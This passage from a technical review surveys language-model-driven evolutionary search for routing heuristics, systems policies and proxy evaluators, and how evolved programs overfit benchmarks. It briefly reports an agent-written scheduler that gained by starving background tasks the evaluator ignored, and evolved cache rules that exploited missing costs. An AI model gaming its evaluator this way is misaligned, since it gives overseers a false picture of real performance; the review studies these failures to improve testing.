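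They also found that evolved instances need to be mixed with ordinary ones. In every search for a new solver, at least 30 or 40% of the instances, depending on the problem, came from the original generator. With a much smaller share, solvers could overfit the evolved generators. Random opponents had a similar stabilizing effect in the Othello experiments.

Test cases can also come from more than one problem. In *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs* (2026), Xie, Zhou and colleagues evolved heuristics on several source problems together, then applied them to new problems without further search. Across 32 variants of vehicle routing and job scheduling, their system had lower average costs than eight other systems with the same budgets.

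### Testing a solver on its own hard instances

*ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), originally called EALG, is an earlier, similar system. It evolves generators and solvers against each other for routing problems but, as Ke and colleagues point out, keeps no lasting pool of either. On the traveling salesman problem, *ACEvo* compares its evolved solver with KGLS, an existing local search method, and with solvers from other language-model systems, including ReEvo. The table gives gaps in percent.

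| Method | Standard, 400 cities | Standard, 1,000 cities | ACEvo's hard instances, 400 cities | ACEvo's hard instances, 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGLS | 0.854 | 1.649 | 7.293 | 7.791 |
| ReEvo | 0.806 | 1.724 | 7.305 | 7.851 |
| ACEvo | 0.859 | 1.656 | 5.484 | 7.672 |

On standard instances, ACEvo performed about as well as the other two. On the hard instances, it had a clear lead at 400 cities that almost disappeared at 1,000. These hard instances came from ACEvo's own generator, which had evolved against its solvers. The lead therefore shows that the solver adapted to that generator, but not that it would do better on hard instances from other sources.

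TSPLIB gives more independent evidence. ACEvo had the smallest gap or tied for it on most of the instances. One of the exceptions was an instance with 439 cities, where ACEvo's gap was 0.60% and ReEvo's was 0.13%.

### Keeping specialists for different kinds of instance

ASRO's equilibrium can combine several solvers, but each search still looks for one new solver that does well against the whole generator mixture. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) instead keeps a separate specialized heuristic for each kind of instance. Its archive is a grid whose axes are measurable features of an instance, such as how the distances between cities are distributed. Each cell holds up to three instances, the heuristic that does best on them, and the language model's notes on what works for that kind of instance.

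In each round, MOSAIC takes pairs of heuristics, preferring ones from distant parts of the grid. For a pair h₁ and h₂, it evolves instances with a high value of

cost of h₁'s solution / cost of h₂'s solution,

and then instances with a low value. This is informativeness scoring with two heuristics at a time. An instance on which both do equally badly has a ratio of 1 and is useless, however hard it is. If the search finds instances that favor each heuristic, MOSAIC fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about an instance's features, to predict which one will win. The language model then uses the comparison to write new heuristics, and MOSAIC tests them on nearby cells. A new heuristic can take over a cell without being good on average.

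At the end, MOSAIC picks a small group of heuristics that complement each other. The user runs them all on a new instance and keeps the best solution. This suits routing, where a computer can try several routes before anyone drives one. It would not work the same way for online bin packing, because nobody can take the items out and start over with another rule.

Gungordu and colleagues evolved heuristics for traveling salesman instances with 50 cities and tested them on several layouts. They compared groups of three heuristics from each system, with GPT-5-nano as the language model. At 50 cities, MOSAIC's gap was 6.01% and the best competitor's was 6.37%. The difference was larger at 200 cities, where the gaps were 12.18% and 15.21%.

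They also removed parts of MOSAIC one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Complete | 9.57% |
| Instances stay fixed | 10.24% |
| New heuristics tested on the whole grid instead of nearby cells | 10.73% |
| One population instead of a grid of specialists | 13.12% |

Freezing the instances made the gap 7% larger in relative terms, and removing the grid made it 37% larger. Removing the grid also removed the local tests and the notes, so the second figure doesn't measure the value of specialists alone. Still, how MOSAIC kept and compared heuristics mattered more in this experiment than whether its instances evolved. As with ASRO, evolving the instances helped, but much of the system's advantage came from other sources.

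### Hard instances and realistic ones

An adversarial generator's objective does not reward it for producing instances like those a user will meet. In the invented payoff matrix above, the equilibrium uses solver A 20% of the time and B 80%, because this limits the damage from traps. But suppose 95% of the instances in real use are ordinary and 5% are traps. A's average gap is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4%, and B's is 5.9%. A is the better choice whenever more than 60% of instances are ordinary, but the payoff matrix does not include how often each kind occurs.

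Such searches can find extreme instances. Gungordu and colleagues ran five traditional route-building methods on MOSAIC's evolved 50-city instances, and the routes were on average 182% longer than the shortest possible. On their ordinary test layouts of the same size, a simple hand-made method produced routes 22% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company might never see a map like the evolved ones.

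Training on hard instances can still be useful if the improvement carries over to other instances. ASRO had a smaller gap than EoH even on the Weibull distribution used to train EoH, so in that case training against difficult sequences did not worsen performance on ordinary ones. ASRO also kept the original instances in every search, which may have helped. For vehicle routing, Ke and colleagues also asked the language model for realistic customer locations and demands, but the generator's score measured only difficulty, so realism was never checked. They suggest that future versions could balance difficulty against realism and diversity.

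Zhu, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Synthetic and Real Routing Problems via LLM-Guided Instance Generation*, gave generators a different aim, which was to produce training instances that help a neural network solve real routing problems. Their system, EvoReal, starts with a network that has learned to solve problems with uniformly placed cities. It trains the network briefly on instances from a new generator, then scores the generator by the network's average gap on a validation set of real problems, where smaller is better. A generator of bizarre, very difficult maps would score badly unless training on them helped with the real problems.

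This is a loose form of predictive scoring. Schmidt and Lipson's predictors had to estimate how well a formula would do on the full data, whereas these generators have to provide useful practice. Both methods use a more trusted measurement to choose which tests to keep, and neither rewards a test just for being difficult.

For the traveling salesman problem, Zhu and colleagues took 70 problems from TSPLIB, used 48 for validation and held out 22. They sorted the 48 into three types and evolved an instance generator for each. They then trained a network at length on instances from all three generators, and finally on real problems. With one network, LEHD, the average gap over all 70 problems fell from 2.48% to 1.05%. They had used most of those problems to choose the generators or train the network, so this figure overstates the gain to expect on new ones. They report that the networks also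 did well on problems not used in training.

Another comparison helps separate the effects of generated and real instances. It used a faster version of LEHD and a somewhat different training setup. The table gives average gaps in percent.

| Further training | Under 200 cities | 200 to 999 | 1,000 to 4,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 3.12 | 11.27 |
| Real problems only | 2.55 | 3.24 | 8.70 |
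| Generated instances only | 1.97 | 2.35 | 6.08 |
| Generated, then real | 1.40 | 2.39 | 5.37 |

Training only on the few real problems made the network worse on the two smaller groups. Training on generated instances worked better in every group, even though each instance had just 100 cities. A small set of real problems was apparently more useful for choosing a source of training instances than for training. But the comparison doesn't include an adversarial generator, so it can't show how much worse training on the hardest instances would have been.

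Realism alone is not enough for a test set either. If every candidate does equally well on a realistic instance, the instance can't help to choose between them. Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *Evolution of Benchmark*, combine both requirements in a system called EoB. It evolves test functions for black-box optimizers, which are programs that look for the best input to a function by trying inputs and seeing only the results. The language model writes the test functions, and each one gets two scores:

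- similarity to a target task, such as planning a drone's path, according to a neural network that summarizes each function in 16 numbers;
- how well it separates the results of ten different optimizers.

The first score keeps the search from separating optimizers by a quirk unrelated to the target task. The second is a form of informativeness scoring. Wang and colleagues found that a language model can make a function harder by adding extreme oscillations, but that this can spoil other properties the benchmark needs.

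Different optimizers can do best on two functions with similar summaries, so the similarity score is only a proxy. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the optimizers' rankings on the evolved functions and on the real target tasks, and report that the rankings were highly consistent. This checks whether the optimizer that does best on the benchmark will also do best on the real task, which is what a benchmark user needs to know. In EoB, the comparison came after the search. A search could also select test functions for agreement with the real rankings, as rank predictors do for formulas, but it would then have to run the optimizers on real tasks and reserve some of those tasks for a final check.

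## Evolved systems programs on workloads they were not selected on

Much of the software in a computer system makes small decisions at high speed, such as which data to keep in fast memory or which job to run next. People have written good rules for most of these decisions, and an evolutionary search usually starts from one of those rules. The test cases are workloads, the streams of requests or instructions that the system must handle. Brooker (2025), writing on his blog, calls overfitting to benchmark workloads a decades-old systemic problem.

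Rules written by people can also do well on one set of workloads and badly on another. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and when the cache is full, a replacement rule determines what to remove. The traditional rule, LRU, removes whatever has gone unused for longest. Mockingjay, published in 2022, predicts when the program will next need each item. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulator. Compared with LRU, Mockingjay made the processor 7.0% faster on memory-intensive programs from SPEC, a standard benchmark suite, but 9.5% slower on recordings of Google's data-center workloads.

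It is therefore not unusual for an evolved program to lose on new workloads. The practical problem is to find the workloads where it loses before it goes into use.

### Comparing a program with the one it replaced

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, built a tool that searches for workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the human program it came from. AIChilles runs both programs on the same workload and looks for four kinds of weakness:

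| Weakness | What happens on at least one valid workload |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The evolved program crashes or returns an invalid result, and the original does not |
| Running time | The evolved program takes more than a set multiple of the original's time |
| Memory | The evolved program's peak memory use exceeds a set multiple of the original's |
| Solution quality | The evolved program's solution gets a lower score than the original's |

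This works without a known correct answer, the lack of which makes software tests hard to evolve. A scoring function rates both programs' solutions, and the old program's score only sets a minimum, so the evolved program can return a different and better solution.

AIChilles also uses the old program to help check which workloads are valid. If the old program fails on a generated workload, AIChilles treats the workload as faulty and revises the generator. It therefore can't find a fault that both programs share.

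A workload's score is the difference in performance between the two programs. MOSAIC also scored instances by comparing two heuristics, but it searched for instances that favored each heuristic, whereas AIChilles searches only for workloads where the evolved program does worse. AIChilles can show that such workloads exist, but not how often they would occur in real use or whether the evolved program's gains on other workloads outweigh its losses.

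### Finding more than one kind of failure

The search has to cover programs with very different inputs, and it has to avoid finding the same crash over and over. It works as follows:

1. A parser extracts the workload's parameters from the evaluator's code, and a language model works out their valid ranges and how they constrain one another.
2. A separate agent for each kind of weakness alters earlier workloads to make new ones.
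3. AIChilles runs the evolved program on each new workload and counts how often each part of the code runs. It skips workloads that repeat behavior it has already explored.
4. It runs the original program on the rest and measures the gap.
5. An archive groups workloads by the behavior they cause and keeps the one with the largest gap in each group.

Counting how often code runs matters because many slowdowns come from repeating the same lines too many times, not from reaching new ones. Finally, AIChilles merges workloads whose failures center on the same function and counts them as one weakness. This only approximates grouping by cause, since one function can contain two faults.

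Zhou and colleagues gave the same six hours to four other methods, including random inputs and a single language-model agent with all the instructions in one prompt. These simpler methods found some crashes but no losses of solution quality, which tend to depend on a particular combination of parameters.

### What the 49 weaknesses were

AIChilles found 49 weaknesses in 30 evolved programs. The programs came from five tasks, three search systems (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) and two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6), and each had the highest benchmark score for its combination of task, system and model.

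| Weakness | Number found | Did it count in the search's own score? |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 25 | In two of the five tasks |
| Memory | 11 | No |
| Correctness | 7 | Yes, on the benchmark workloads |
| Solution quality | 6 | Yes, on the benchmark workloads |

The six losses of quality most resemble overfitting, because the search selected programs for their quality. But one bad workload doesn't prove that a program is worse on average.

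Most of the seven correctness failures probably also come from a benchmark that was too narrow. One occurred in a program that decides how many copies to make of each "expert", a specialized part of a large language model. The original program adds one copy at a time, always for the expert with the most traffic per copy. The evolved version saves time by choosing as many as 20 experts at once from a ranked list and adding a copy of each. With 8 experts and 288 places to fill, the list runs out after 8 entries and the program crashes. Even when it doesn't crash, the evolved version can allocate copies less well, because an expert with most of the traffic may need several copies in a row but gets only one per batch.

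The 11 memory weaknesses are different because none of the five evaluators scored the program's own memory use, so the search did not favor programs that used less. In a task that orders database transactions, the original program builds one sequence and tries a few candidates for each position. The version from GPT-5 and AdaEvolve explores many partial sequences and stores every one it has scored. This version had five weaknesses in running time and four in memory.

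The evaluators for copying experts and for arranging database rows took speed into account, so a slowdown in those tasks means that the benchmark lacked the workloads that cause it. The other three evaluators did not measure speed. Adding larger workloads to them would not have helped by itself, because the extra time would still not have affected the score. Timing the programs on small workloads might not have helped either, because the slowdown can be negligible at that size.

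Other projects have found costs missing from the score without searching for hard workloads. In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote fifty cache rules, each required to report how much memory it used for its own records. All fifty reported too little and so exceeded their budgets. Gupta and colleagues found a cache replacement rule that appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4%. The rule skipped the cache when the processor wrote data. Their simulator did not support this, so the skipped writes never reached the simulated memory.

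### A 45-line rule and its two successors

Zhou and colleagues began with a program called Prism, which assigns language models to a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). Each model needs room for its weights, and the memory left over stores intermediate results for the requests in progress. The pressure on a GPU is

pressure = total request load of its models / memory left over.

A placement scores well if the highest pressure on any GPU is low. The original 45-line rule sorts the models by request load and puts each one on the GPU that currently has the lowest pressure, provided it fits.

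OpenEvolve's successor has 66 lines and changes two things. It sorts the models by load multiplied by size, so large models tend to go first. It then chooses the GPU by the pressure after placement, with a penalty if that would exceed the pressure on every other GPU. Two invented workloads, each with three models and two 80 GB GPUs, show how this can help or hurt:

| Models (load, size) | Worst pressure, original | Worst pressure, 66-line version |
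|---|---|---|
| (6, 10 GB), (1.5, 60 GB), (1, 15 GB) | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| (6, 2 GB), (3, 10 GB), (3, 10 GB) | 0.10 | 0.13 |

In the top row, the original rule puts the last model beside the 60 GB one because that GPU has slightly lower pressure, which leaves only 5 GB free. The evolved rule looks ahead and avoids this. In the bottom row, the evolved rule places the two larger models first, one on each GPU, so the small, busy model has to share a GPU with one of them. The original rule places the busy model first and puts the other two together. A benchmark made up mostly of workloads like the top one would favor the evolved rule, but Zhou and colleagues found that the evolved rule loses on workloads with many small, busy models.

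The 66-line version is also slower because, for every GPU it considers, it scans all the others to calculate the penalty. With M models and G GPUs, the number of steps grows as M × G², compared with M × G for the original. That is about 10 times as many steps on a cluster of 10 GPUs and 100 times as many on a cluster of 100. Storing the two highest pressures would be enough to calculate every penalty without these scans, but this change would not have raised the score.

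Engram's successor has 456 lines and scores higher on the benchmark. It tries many orders and placement rules, then repeatedly tests whether moving or swapping models would help. It keeps only changes that bring an immediate improvement, so it can get stuck when reaching a better placement requires a temporary loss. The search also takes time. A cluster may need a new placement whenever demand shifts, and it keeps the old one until the program finishes.

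Zhou and colleagues describe the loss of quality in Engram's program based on manual inspection. Their automated count of quality weaknesses was zero for every Engram program, so a zero count does not prove that a program is safe.

### Putting the discovered workloads back into the search

The researchers then added AIChilles to AdaEvolve's search, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. AIChilles spent 100 iterations looking for weaknesses in each new candidate. If it found any, the candidate received a penalty of −100, which was in effect a veto, and the language model was given the workload and the kind of weakness. A comparison version only included a warning about the four kinds of weakness in the model's prompt. The table gives the change in benchmark score relative to the human program.

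| Task | Ordinary search | Warning in the prompt | AIChilles in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs (Prism) | +20% | +11% | 0% |
| Ordering transactions | +50% | +17% | +4% |
| Arranging database rows | +5% | +6% | +3% |
| Copying experts | +12% | +9% | +21% |
| Sending data between clouds | −0.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% |

With the warning, the programs for every task still had at least one kind of weakness. When AIChilles was part of the search, it found no weaknesses in the final programs, but the gain disappeared for Prism and nearly disappeared for ordering transactions. For copying experts, the gain grew. The feedback may have steered the model away from the faulty batching, or the search may have had a luckier run.

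Some of the lost 20% and 46 points was probably real improvement that came with drawbacks, rather than overfitting, because the veto applies to any weakness, however rare, and to slow programs as well as bad solutions. A placement program that takes three times as long may still be worth using if it runs once an hour. A penalty based on how common and how serious each weakness is would keep more of the real improvement, but somebody would have to supply those figures.

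The final check also used the tool that had guided the search, so it was not independent. Because the reported scores come from the original benchmark, they don't show whether the safer programs do better on average on other workloads.

### Processor designs on held-out traces

Blasberg, Kypriotis and Skarlatos (2026) report a more favorable result in *Agentic Architect*. They evolved parts of a simulated processor, including the cache replacement rule and the prefetcher, which guesses what data a program will need and fetches it early. The workloads were traces, which are recordings of what a program did as it ran, and some were kept out of the search.

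The April version of the work used 11 SPEC traces. The table gives average speed relative to LRU for cache replacement and relative to no prefetching for the prefetcher.

| Evolved design | Traces in the search | Speed on those traces | Speed on the held-out traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefetcher | 3 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| Replacement rule | 5 | 1.13 | 1.004 |

The prefetcher did as well on eight unseen traces as on the three used to select it. Over all 11 traces it reached 1.76, compared with 1.59 for the human design it started from.

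The choice of traces explains at least part of the replacement rule's drop, which looks like severe overfitting. Replacement matters a lot on two of the 11 traces, and the reported speeds imply that both were among the five used in the search. If the held-out traces leave almost nothing to gain, even a perfect rule would score close to 1 on them. A better check would compare the evolved rule with Mockingjay, its starting point, on the held-out traces alone, but the published averages for Mockingjay cover all 11. On that full set the two are close, with the evolved rule at 1.062 and Mockingjay at 1.056.

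In a later revision, Blasberg and colleagues selected prefetchers and replacement rules on 58 or 64 traces and tested them on 155 or 127 others. Many of the gains held, though some designs ranked differently. The April experiments had already shown that a higher search score doesn't guarantee a better design. AdaEvolve's replacement rule scored higher on the search traces, but OpenEvolve's scored higher over all 11 traces, 1.062 to 1.048.

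These designs also need storage that the April score did not count. The evolved replacement rule needs 783 KB for its own records to manage a cache of only 2 MB, while Mockingjay needs 168 KB. For an improvement of 0.6 percentage points, a chip designer might well prefer to use that space for a larger cache.

### Why some gains carried over

The two projects partly disagree because they test programs for different things. Suppose an evolved design is 10% faster on 99 workloads and runs at half speed on one. It is still about 9% faster on average, so it easily passes a held-out test. AIChilles can report a weakness from the one slow workload alone. Both results would be correct, and which matters more depends on whether the system can tolerate an occasional very bad case.

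The kind of program also matters. A placement program may have to handle ten GPUs or a thousand, and a method that is fast at one size can be far too slow at another. The processor in Blasberg and colleagues' simulator stays the same size on every trace, and the search rejected candidates that took too long to simulate. So slowdowns that grow with problem size, which make up much of AIChilles's count, had little chance to appear.

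Variety in the traces probably helped the prefetcher. Its three search traces covered regular steps through memory, long streams, and chains in which each item contains the location of the next. Blasberg and colleagues describe the unseen traces as combinations of these patterns. A new trace does not always help, though. When they searched for a cache replacement rule, swapping one trace for the one most sensitive to the rule lowered average performance by 4%, which they attribute to the new trace dominating the score.

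Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026), in *POLYMORPH*, used much less varied tests. They evolved rules for the page cache, where an operating system keeps recently used file data, and scored each candidate on a single four-minute segment of a trace. OpenEvolve's rules contained many fixed numbers that seemed to suit that segment. The researchers also had a coding agent write rules with more information about the workload, and in some runs with four separate one-minute segments. On later, unseen parts of the traces, the best of all these rules was on average 2.9% faster than Linux's standard rule, compared with 4.2% for an existing rule written by people.

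Something similar happened with a scheduler, which decides which task runs next. A coding agent's best policy improved performance 3.95-fold on the four workloads used to develop it and 2.16-fold on two others. Part of the policy's advantage on the original four came from almost stopping some background tasks that the score didn't count, so it had both overfitted and exploited an omission in the evaluator.

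In Sysman and colleagues' own system, an agent writes one general page-cache rule with adjustable settings instead of fixed numbers, and a small program without a language model keeps tuning those settings while the real workload runs. The program keeps a change only if it beats a fresh measurement of the old setting by more than 4% twice in a row. On the unseen parts of the traces, the tuned rule was 8.4% faster than the standard rule. The evolved prefetcher also adjusts itself. Every 256 memory accesses, it checks which of its prediction methods are working and switches off the poor ones.

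Adjustment during use can't be the whole explanation, because the evolved replacement rule also adapts and gained almost nothing on held-out traces. Adjustment still makes a design less dependent on the workloads it was selected on, since the final settings are chosen on the workload it runs in use. This requires that the system can measure its performance while it runs and that mistakes are easy enough to undo.

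Tuning for one workload can be the goal. Gupta and colleagues adjusted 13 settings of an evolved replacement rule separately for each SPEC program and gained another 1.5% on average. This isn't overfitting if the chip will load the matching settings whenever it runs each program. But if the workload changes and the settings don't, the chip may have the same problem as Mockingjay on Google's traces.

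## Evaluators corrected by slow real measurements

Testing one change to PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can take more than an hour. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (Cheng, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new rule for which data to keep in memory. Recompiling the database takes 3 minutes, loading a standard benchmark takes 30, and running the queries takes another 30. At that rate, testing 300 candidates would take about 13 days. *Janus* gives even longer times for other tests, about four days to put a battery cell through 100 charging cycles and 11 to 27 hours to simulate five seconds of traffic in a large data center. By contrast, a computer can check AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in less than a millisecond.

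A search with such slow tests needs a proxy evaluator to score most of its candidates. Earlier searches scored formulas with fitness predictors, corrected by occasional exact scores, and robots with simulators, corrected by occasional physical trials. In two projects from 2026, language models write and revise the proxy.

### How a search exploits a frozen proxy

*Janus* shows what can happen without correction, using green fluorescent protein (GFP). The researchers fitted a proxy to variants close to the natural jellyfish protein, then searched for brighter ones without updating it. As the search moved away from the natural sequence, the proxy's scores rose to about 5.6, while the measured fluorescence of the selected proteins fell to about 2.9.

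The typical brightness of GFP from the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* drops sharply after three or four random mutations, according to *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*. The training data for a proxy fitted close to the natural sequence contains few such drops, so the proxy probably keeps adding up small predicted gains from single mutations after the real protein has stopped glowing.

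Anyone looking for a protein with new properties faces this problem. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) write in *Is novelty predictable?* that the search has to go beyond the training data, where a model is least trustworthy. The sequences that the model has to judge next also depend on the data used to fit it, even though the relationship between a protein's sequence and its brightness stays the same. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Nobody can collect training data for those sequences in advance, because they aren't known until the model exists. One solution is to refit the model each time the search moves.

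A frozen evaluator can still work if it scores observed behavior instead of predicting it. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) evolved an evaluator for robot-control programs. They applied competing versions of the evaluator to the same recorded runs of a starting program and had a language model vote on them. They then froze the winner and used it to evolve the control programs, which beat those from adapted versions of two existing methods and also did better in unseen scenes. Every program still ran in the robot simulator, so the evaluator could score what the program did there. It could still misjudge kinds of behavior missing from the original recordings.

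### Changing the simulator between searches

Cheng and colleagues nest two searches. An inner loop evolves solutions, and an outer loop changes the evaluator based on how those solutions perform in PostgreSQL. They apply this to three database problems, using the standard benchmarks TPC-H, TPC-DS and DSB.

| Problem | What the outer loop changes | Data used in the search | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
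| Which data to keep in memory | The simulator | Some TPC-H queries | All TPC-H queries, including those |
| Which indexes to build | The measure of performance | TPC-DS | TPC-DS, and TPC-H as an unseen workload |
| How to rewrite queries | The queries and rewriting rules to test | One version of each TPC-H and DSB query | Both versions |

PostgreSQL keeps some of its blocks of data, called pages, in memory, and its replacement rule is called an eviction policy. One round of the outer loop goes as follows:

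1. A language model writes variants of the simulator, using PostgreSQL's code and the measured performance of existing policies.
2. OpenEvolve evolves eviction policies in these simulators for 50 iterations.
3. The system builds the best policies into PostgreSQL, checks that they work correctly and measures their performance.
4. It ranks the simulators by how well their best policies performed, and uses the measurements to revise them.

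As with EvoReal's instance generators, this is predictive scoring only in a loose sense. A simulator can get every running time wrong and still rank first if it leads the inner search to a good policy. The ranking also depends on luck, since an accurate simulator can rank low if the inner search's 50 iterations happen to produce nothing good.

The first simulator closely copied PostgreSQL's internal data structures but left out each running query's progress through a table, which another part of the database tracks. The search therefore couldn't find policies that predict which pages a query will need next, as the best existing policy, PBM-Sampling, does. Other early versions allowed unrealistic methods, such as scanning every page in memory. Giving the language model three existing policies, with their code and measured results, showed it what information a policy can get in PostgreSQL and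 which methods are practical.

The outer loop also changed the score. The score was initially the hit rate, the share of requests for which the page is already in memory. But some misses take longer than others, because PostgreSQL has to write a changed page to disk before removing it. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, policy X misses 10 and writes 8 changed pages, while policy Y misses 12 and writes one. The final simulator counts 100 microseconds for a random read and 200 for removing a changed page. The total delay is therefore 2,600 microseconds for X and 1,400 for Y, although X has the higher hit rate.

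After five rounds, the best policy, which favors removing unchanged pages, had a hit rate up to 19.8% higher than the best existing policy and read 11.4% less data from disk. These results were measured in PostgreSQL, so they don't depend on the simulator being right. But they include the queries used in the search, so they can't show how the policy would perform on an unseen workload.

The real tests matter because language models are unreliable judges of whether a simulator's flaws affect a decision. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models pairs of design problems that differed in workload. The same flawed simulator favored the same design in both problems, but a reference simulator favored that design in only one. GPT-6 Astra got both problems right in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while every other model succeeded less than half the time. About a quarter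 of the answers that correctly identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. For systems like Cheng and colleagues', in which a language model also modifies the simulator, Hwang and colleagues recommend a reference that stays independent of the evolving simulator, which the measurements in PostgreSQL provide.

### Replacing an estimate with a measurement

An index is a data structure that speeds up some queries but takes up storage. Researchers usually compare methods for choosing indexes by the database's own estimate of how much work the queries will take, which can rank the methods in the wrong order. On the TPC-H benchmark, the DB2Advis method cut the estimated work by 49.7% and the Extend method cut it by 42.6%, yet the queries ran about 8% slower with DB2Advis than with Extend. The estimate counts every page as read from disk, for instance, even if it is already in memory.

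The outer loop tried several mixtures of estimates and measured times before settling on measured time alone, so it did not produce a faster substitute for measurement. But the times of identical runs differed more than the times of different methods, and taking the median of several runs wasn't enough. Much of the variation came from what earlier queries had left in memory and from background processes. To reduce this noise, the final procedure runs each query once to warm up and then times it separately, always in the same order.

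TPC-DS queries ran 6.3% faster with the evolved method than with the best existing method, even though the evolved method's estimated saving was about nine percentage points smaller. TPC-H queries, which were not used in the search, ran 5.8% faster. This is the best evidence in the three studies that a gain carries over to a different workload.

The measurement procedure limits what the result shows. Warming up each query removes much of the competition for memory that occurs when many queries run together, and the final test also warmed up every query. Cheng and colleagues also left four long-running queries out of each benchmark because indexes hardly help them, and including these queries would have made the percentage gains smaller.

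### Choosing which queries to test next

A database can often run a query faster in a different but equivalent form. A rewriting rule makes one change of this kind, such as turning a nested subquery into a join, which combines rows from several tables. The order of the rules matters, and twenty rules can form almost 1.9 million sequences of five different rules. When Cheng and colleagues tried to evolve a single policy for applying the rules by testing it on whole benchmarks, the search soon stalled, with results far worse than the best existing system's.

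They then used the outer loop to collect evidence about which rules help which queries. In each of five rounds, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the results so far and plans the next experiments. It may try a successful sequence of rules on queries with a similar structure, examine queries no rule has helped yet, or investigate why a rule made a query slower. PostgreSQL runs only the chosen queries with the chosen rules. The inner loop then uses the accumulated running times to produce a program that picks rules based on a query's features.

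An invented example shows why the choice of query matters. Suppose the search has tested a rule that removes nested subqueries on two queries:

| Query | Tables | Joins a table to itself | Time without the rule | Time with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | no | 40 s | 4 s |
| B | 8 | yes | 10 s | 25 s |

Either the self-join or the number of tables could explain why B got slower. Testing a query with eight tables and no self-join would help decide between these explanations, while another query like A would probably just show another gain. If the rule makes the eight-table query faster, the policy should avoid the rule only for queries with self-joins. The policy that Cheng and colleagues evolved contains a condition of this kind.

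Choosing tests this way resembles informativeness scoring, except that the language model chooses after reading the results, without a numerical score for each query.

The outer loop also narrows the range of rules by skipping those that can't apply to a query, requiring simple changes before structural ones, and excluding combinations that have slowed down similar queries. This last restriction saves time but can make a mistake permanent. If the result for B led the search to exclude the rule for every query with eight tables, it would never run the test that could show the exclusion was wrong.

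The table gives running times in seconds. R-Bot is an existing system that uses a language model to choose rules for each query as it arrives.

| | TPC-H, average | TPC-H, median | DSB, average | DSB, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL alone | 47.56 | 5.47 | 19.58 | 2.50 |
| R-Bot with GPT-5 | 22.55 | 5.47 | 11.55 | 1.87 |
| Evolved policy | 8.78 | 4.76 | 2.85 | 1.62 |

These times leave out the rewriting itself, which takes the evolved policy less than a millisecond and R-Bot more than a minute on average.

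The averages improve much more than the medians because a few very slow queries account for most of the gain. Over the 44 TPC-H queries, the total saving compared with PostgreSQL alone is about 1,700 seconds. One query dropped from more than 300 seconds to 7.3 seconds. Six savings of that size would make up the total.

Each query has two versions with different constants, such as dates, and the search tested only one. The published averages combine both versions, so they don't show results for the unseen ones alone. Even the unseen versions have the same structure as queries in the search, so they are a much weaker test than a new benchmark. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), an earlier paper led by Cheng, recommends separate validation sets and varied tests that include unusual cases.

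The study also doesn't compare the language model's choice of queries with random queries that use the same number of PostgreSQL runs. Random tests have been a strong baseline elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the queries well.

### Evaluators written as programs

In Janus, the evaluators change during a single search as real results arrive. Each evaluator is a Python program, and a language model writes its structure, including the features it calculates, its equations and its conditions. Janus then fits any adjustable numbers, such as coefficients and thresholds, to the real results so far. A new result can therefore change an evaluator's predictions without another call to the language model.

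Writing the structure first lets an evaluator use knowledge that a handful of measurements can't provide. In one experiment, proxies had to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts losing packets. Losses stay near zero until the network reaches its capacity and then rise abruptly. The researchers fitted each proxy to 12 simulations and tested it on eight other network settings. The program written by a language model missed the start of congestion by 0.5 steps on average, where a step is the gap between consecutive tested numbers of senders. The best of five standard statistical models missed it by 2.125 steps. The language model could write a capacity limit into the equations, whereas the statistical models had to infer it from 12 points.

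### Scoring an evaluator by its ranking

Janus fits each evaluator to an archive of candidates with known real scores, then gives the evaluator a score of its own:

F = λ_R × (1 − R) + λ_N × N + λ_ρ × ρ.

The three λs are weights. To calculate the other terms, Janus looks at the k candidates that the evaluator ranks highest:

- R, the regret, measures how far the best of those k falls short of the best candidate in the archive.
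- N measures how closely the top k match the true top k in order. It divides each chosen candidate's real score by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides by the highest total possible.
- ρ measures how well the evaluator orders the whole archive. It gets less weight than the other two.

Suppose the archive has five candidates and k is 2.

| Candidate | Real score | Predicted by P | Predicted by Q |
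|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average error | | 0.13 | 0.30 |

P has less than half the average error of Q. But if only one real test were possible, P would select C, while Q would select A, the best candidate. With two tests, P would select C and B, missing A.

Measures of the overall order can't separate P and Q, which both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the real scores. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) defines a ranking loss that counts pairs in the wrong order, and P and Q each get three of the ten pairs wrong. P misorders the best three candidates, while Q misorders the worst three. If R is the shortfall divided by the range of real scores, P has R = 0.17 and N = 0.72, while Q has R = 0 and N = 1. With weights of 0.4 on 1 −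 R, 0.4 on N and 0.2 on the rank correlation, P scores 0.74 and Q scores 0.92.

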